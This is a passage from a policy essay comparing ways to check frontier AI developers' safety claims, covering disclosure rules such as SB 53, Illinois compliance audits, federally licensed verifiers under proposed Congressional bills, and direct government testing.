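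Accounts of the Illinois law differ on what its audits will examine. Kalkar and colleagues describe the audits as covering catastrophic risk assessments, which suggests that auditors will examine the substance of those assessments. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accountants and expects them to verify that a company follows the law and its own safety protocols. The law requires each developer to publish a framework and update it every year, so much of the audit could consist of comparing the company's conduct with that framework.

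Compliance checks could still catch a company that ignores its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a report on the model. They also suit large accounting firms, which have more staff than specialist evaluators do. But most frameworks scored poorly in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so a company could follow its framework fully without managing risk well. Companies might also respond to compliance audits by making fewer specific promises.

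### The case against disclosure alone

Disclosure costs little, leaves companies free to improve their methods and doesn't require more evaluators than now exist. Its main weakness is that a regulator has trouble spotting a misleading report if nobody independent has seen the evidence behind it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. It quotes the California report on AI policy, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the evidence.

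Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was never meant to rely on companies' word alone. Ziosi and co-authors want California to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They have varied interests in the outcome, as one works for Transluce, which evaluates models, and another has since joined Anthropic. Supporters who reply this way concede most of the objection, because a state with a strong system for checking disclosures no longer relies on disclosure alone.

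### The case against compulsory audits

Compulsory audits would cover companies that would never volunteer for one, and careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage for letting evaluators in. But a law that forces companies to buy audits also creates a market for lenient auditors, as happened in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory and plants chose their own auditors.

The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, argues that auditors have reputations to protect. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The example also weakens the argument, because the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving the books. An AI auditor might worry even less about its reputation, since a missed danger could go unnoticed for years.

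The reforms in Gujarat showed that better-designed audits can work. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent, which achieves only part of what those reforms did.

### The case against licensed verifiers

Two proposals in Congress would have the federal government license private verifiers, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop evaluation standards. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license the IVOs and would override some state AI laws.

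Freedman and Hadfield argue that verifiers under the FRONTIER bill would not only check compliance but also judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They expect licensing to create a profession outside the developers by giving engineers and auditors a reason to specialise. They also think insurers could use the findings to price risks that they currently cannot assess. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs and published the survey on trust in independent experts, in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs.

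The hardest problem for this approach is that licensing depends on the government's own expertise. An agency that cannot judge whether an AI model is dangerous may also struggle to judge whether a verifier does this well. Verifiers could then compete for customers by being lenient, and keep their licences because their paperwork was in order.

An agency could prevent this by repeating a small sample of the evaluations, as the engineers in Gujarat did, or by giving verifiers models with known flaws. Either check would still need some experts, but fewer than testing every model would. The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This might persuade cautious firms to enter a risky business, but it would remove one of the few penalties for a careless evaluation.

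### The case against direct government testing

Governments could avoid the conflicts of interest in private auditing by testing models themselves, because a public agency doesn't need to win a developer's next contract. They also have classified knowledge about weapons to draw on. None of the American measures in the table requires such tests, and the British institute has no regulation to enforce. The European Commission's power to demand access to a model is the closest to such a requirement.

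Finding staff is the obvious difficulty. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the Commission's AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200. They warned that the usual recruitment methods would lose many of the best candidates to the British institute. That institute has hired leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying far more than government normally does and hiring quickly. Its record shows that a determined government can solve much of this problem.

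Political independence may be harder to secure. CAISI belongs to a department that answers to the president, and Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. An agency in that position could take no money from developers and still face pressure not to delay an American model. A government could also use safety tests to punish a company it disliked. Legislators could reduce both dangers by giving the testers fixed terms, requiring them to publish their methods and letting courts review their decisions, though each protection would make it slower to act on a dangerous model.
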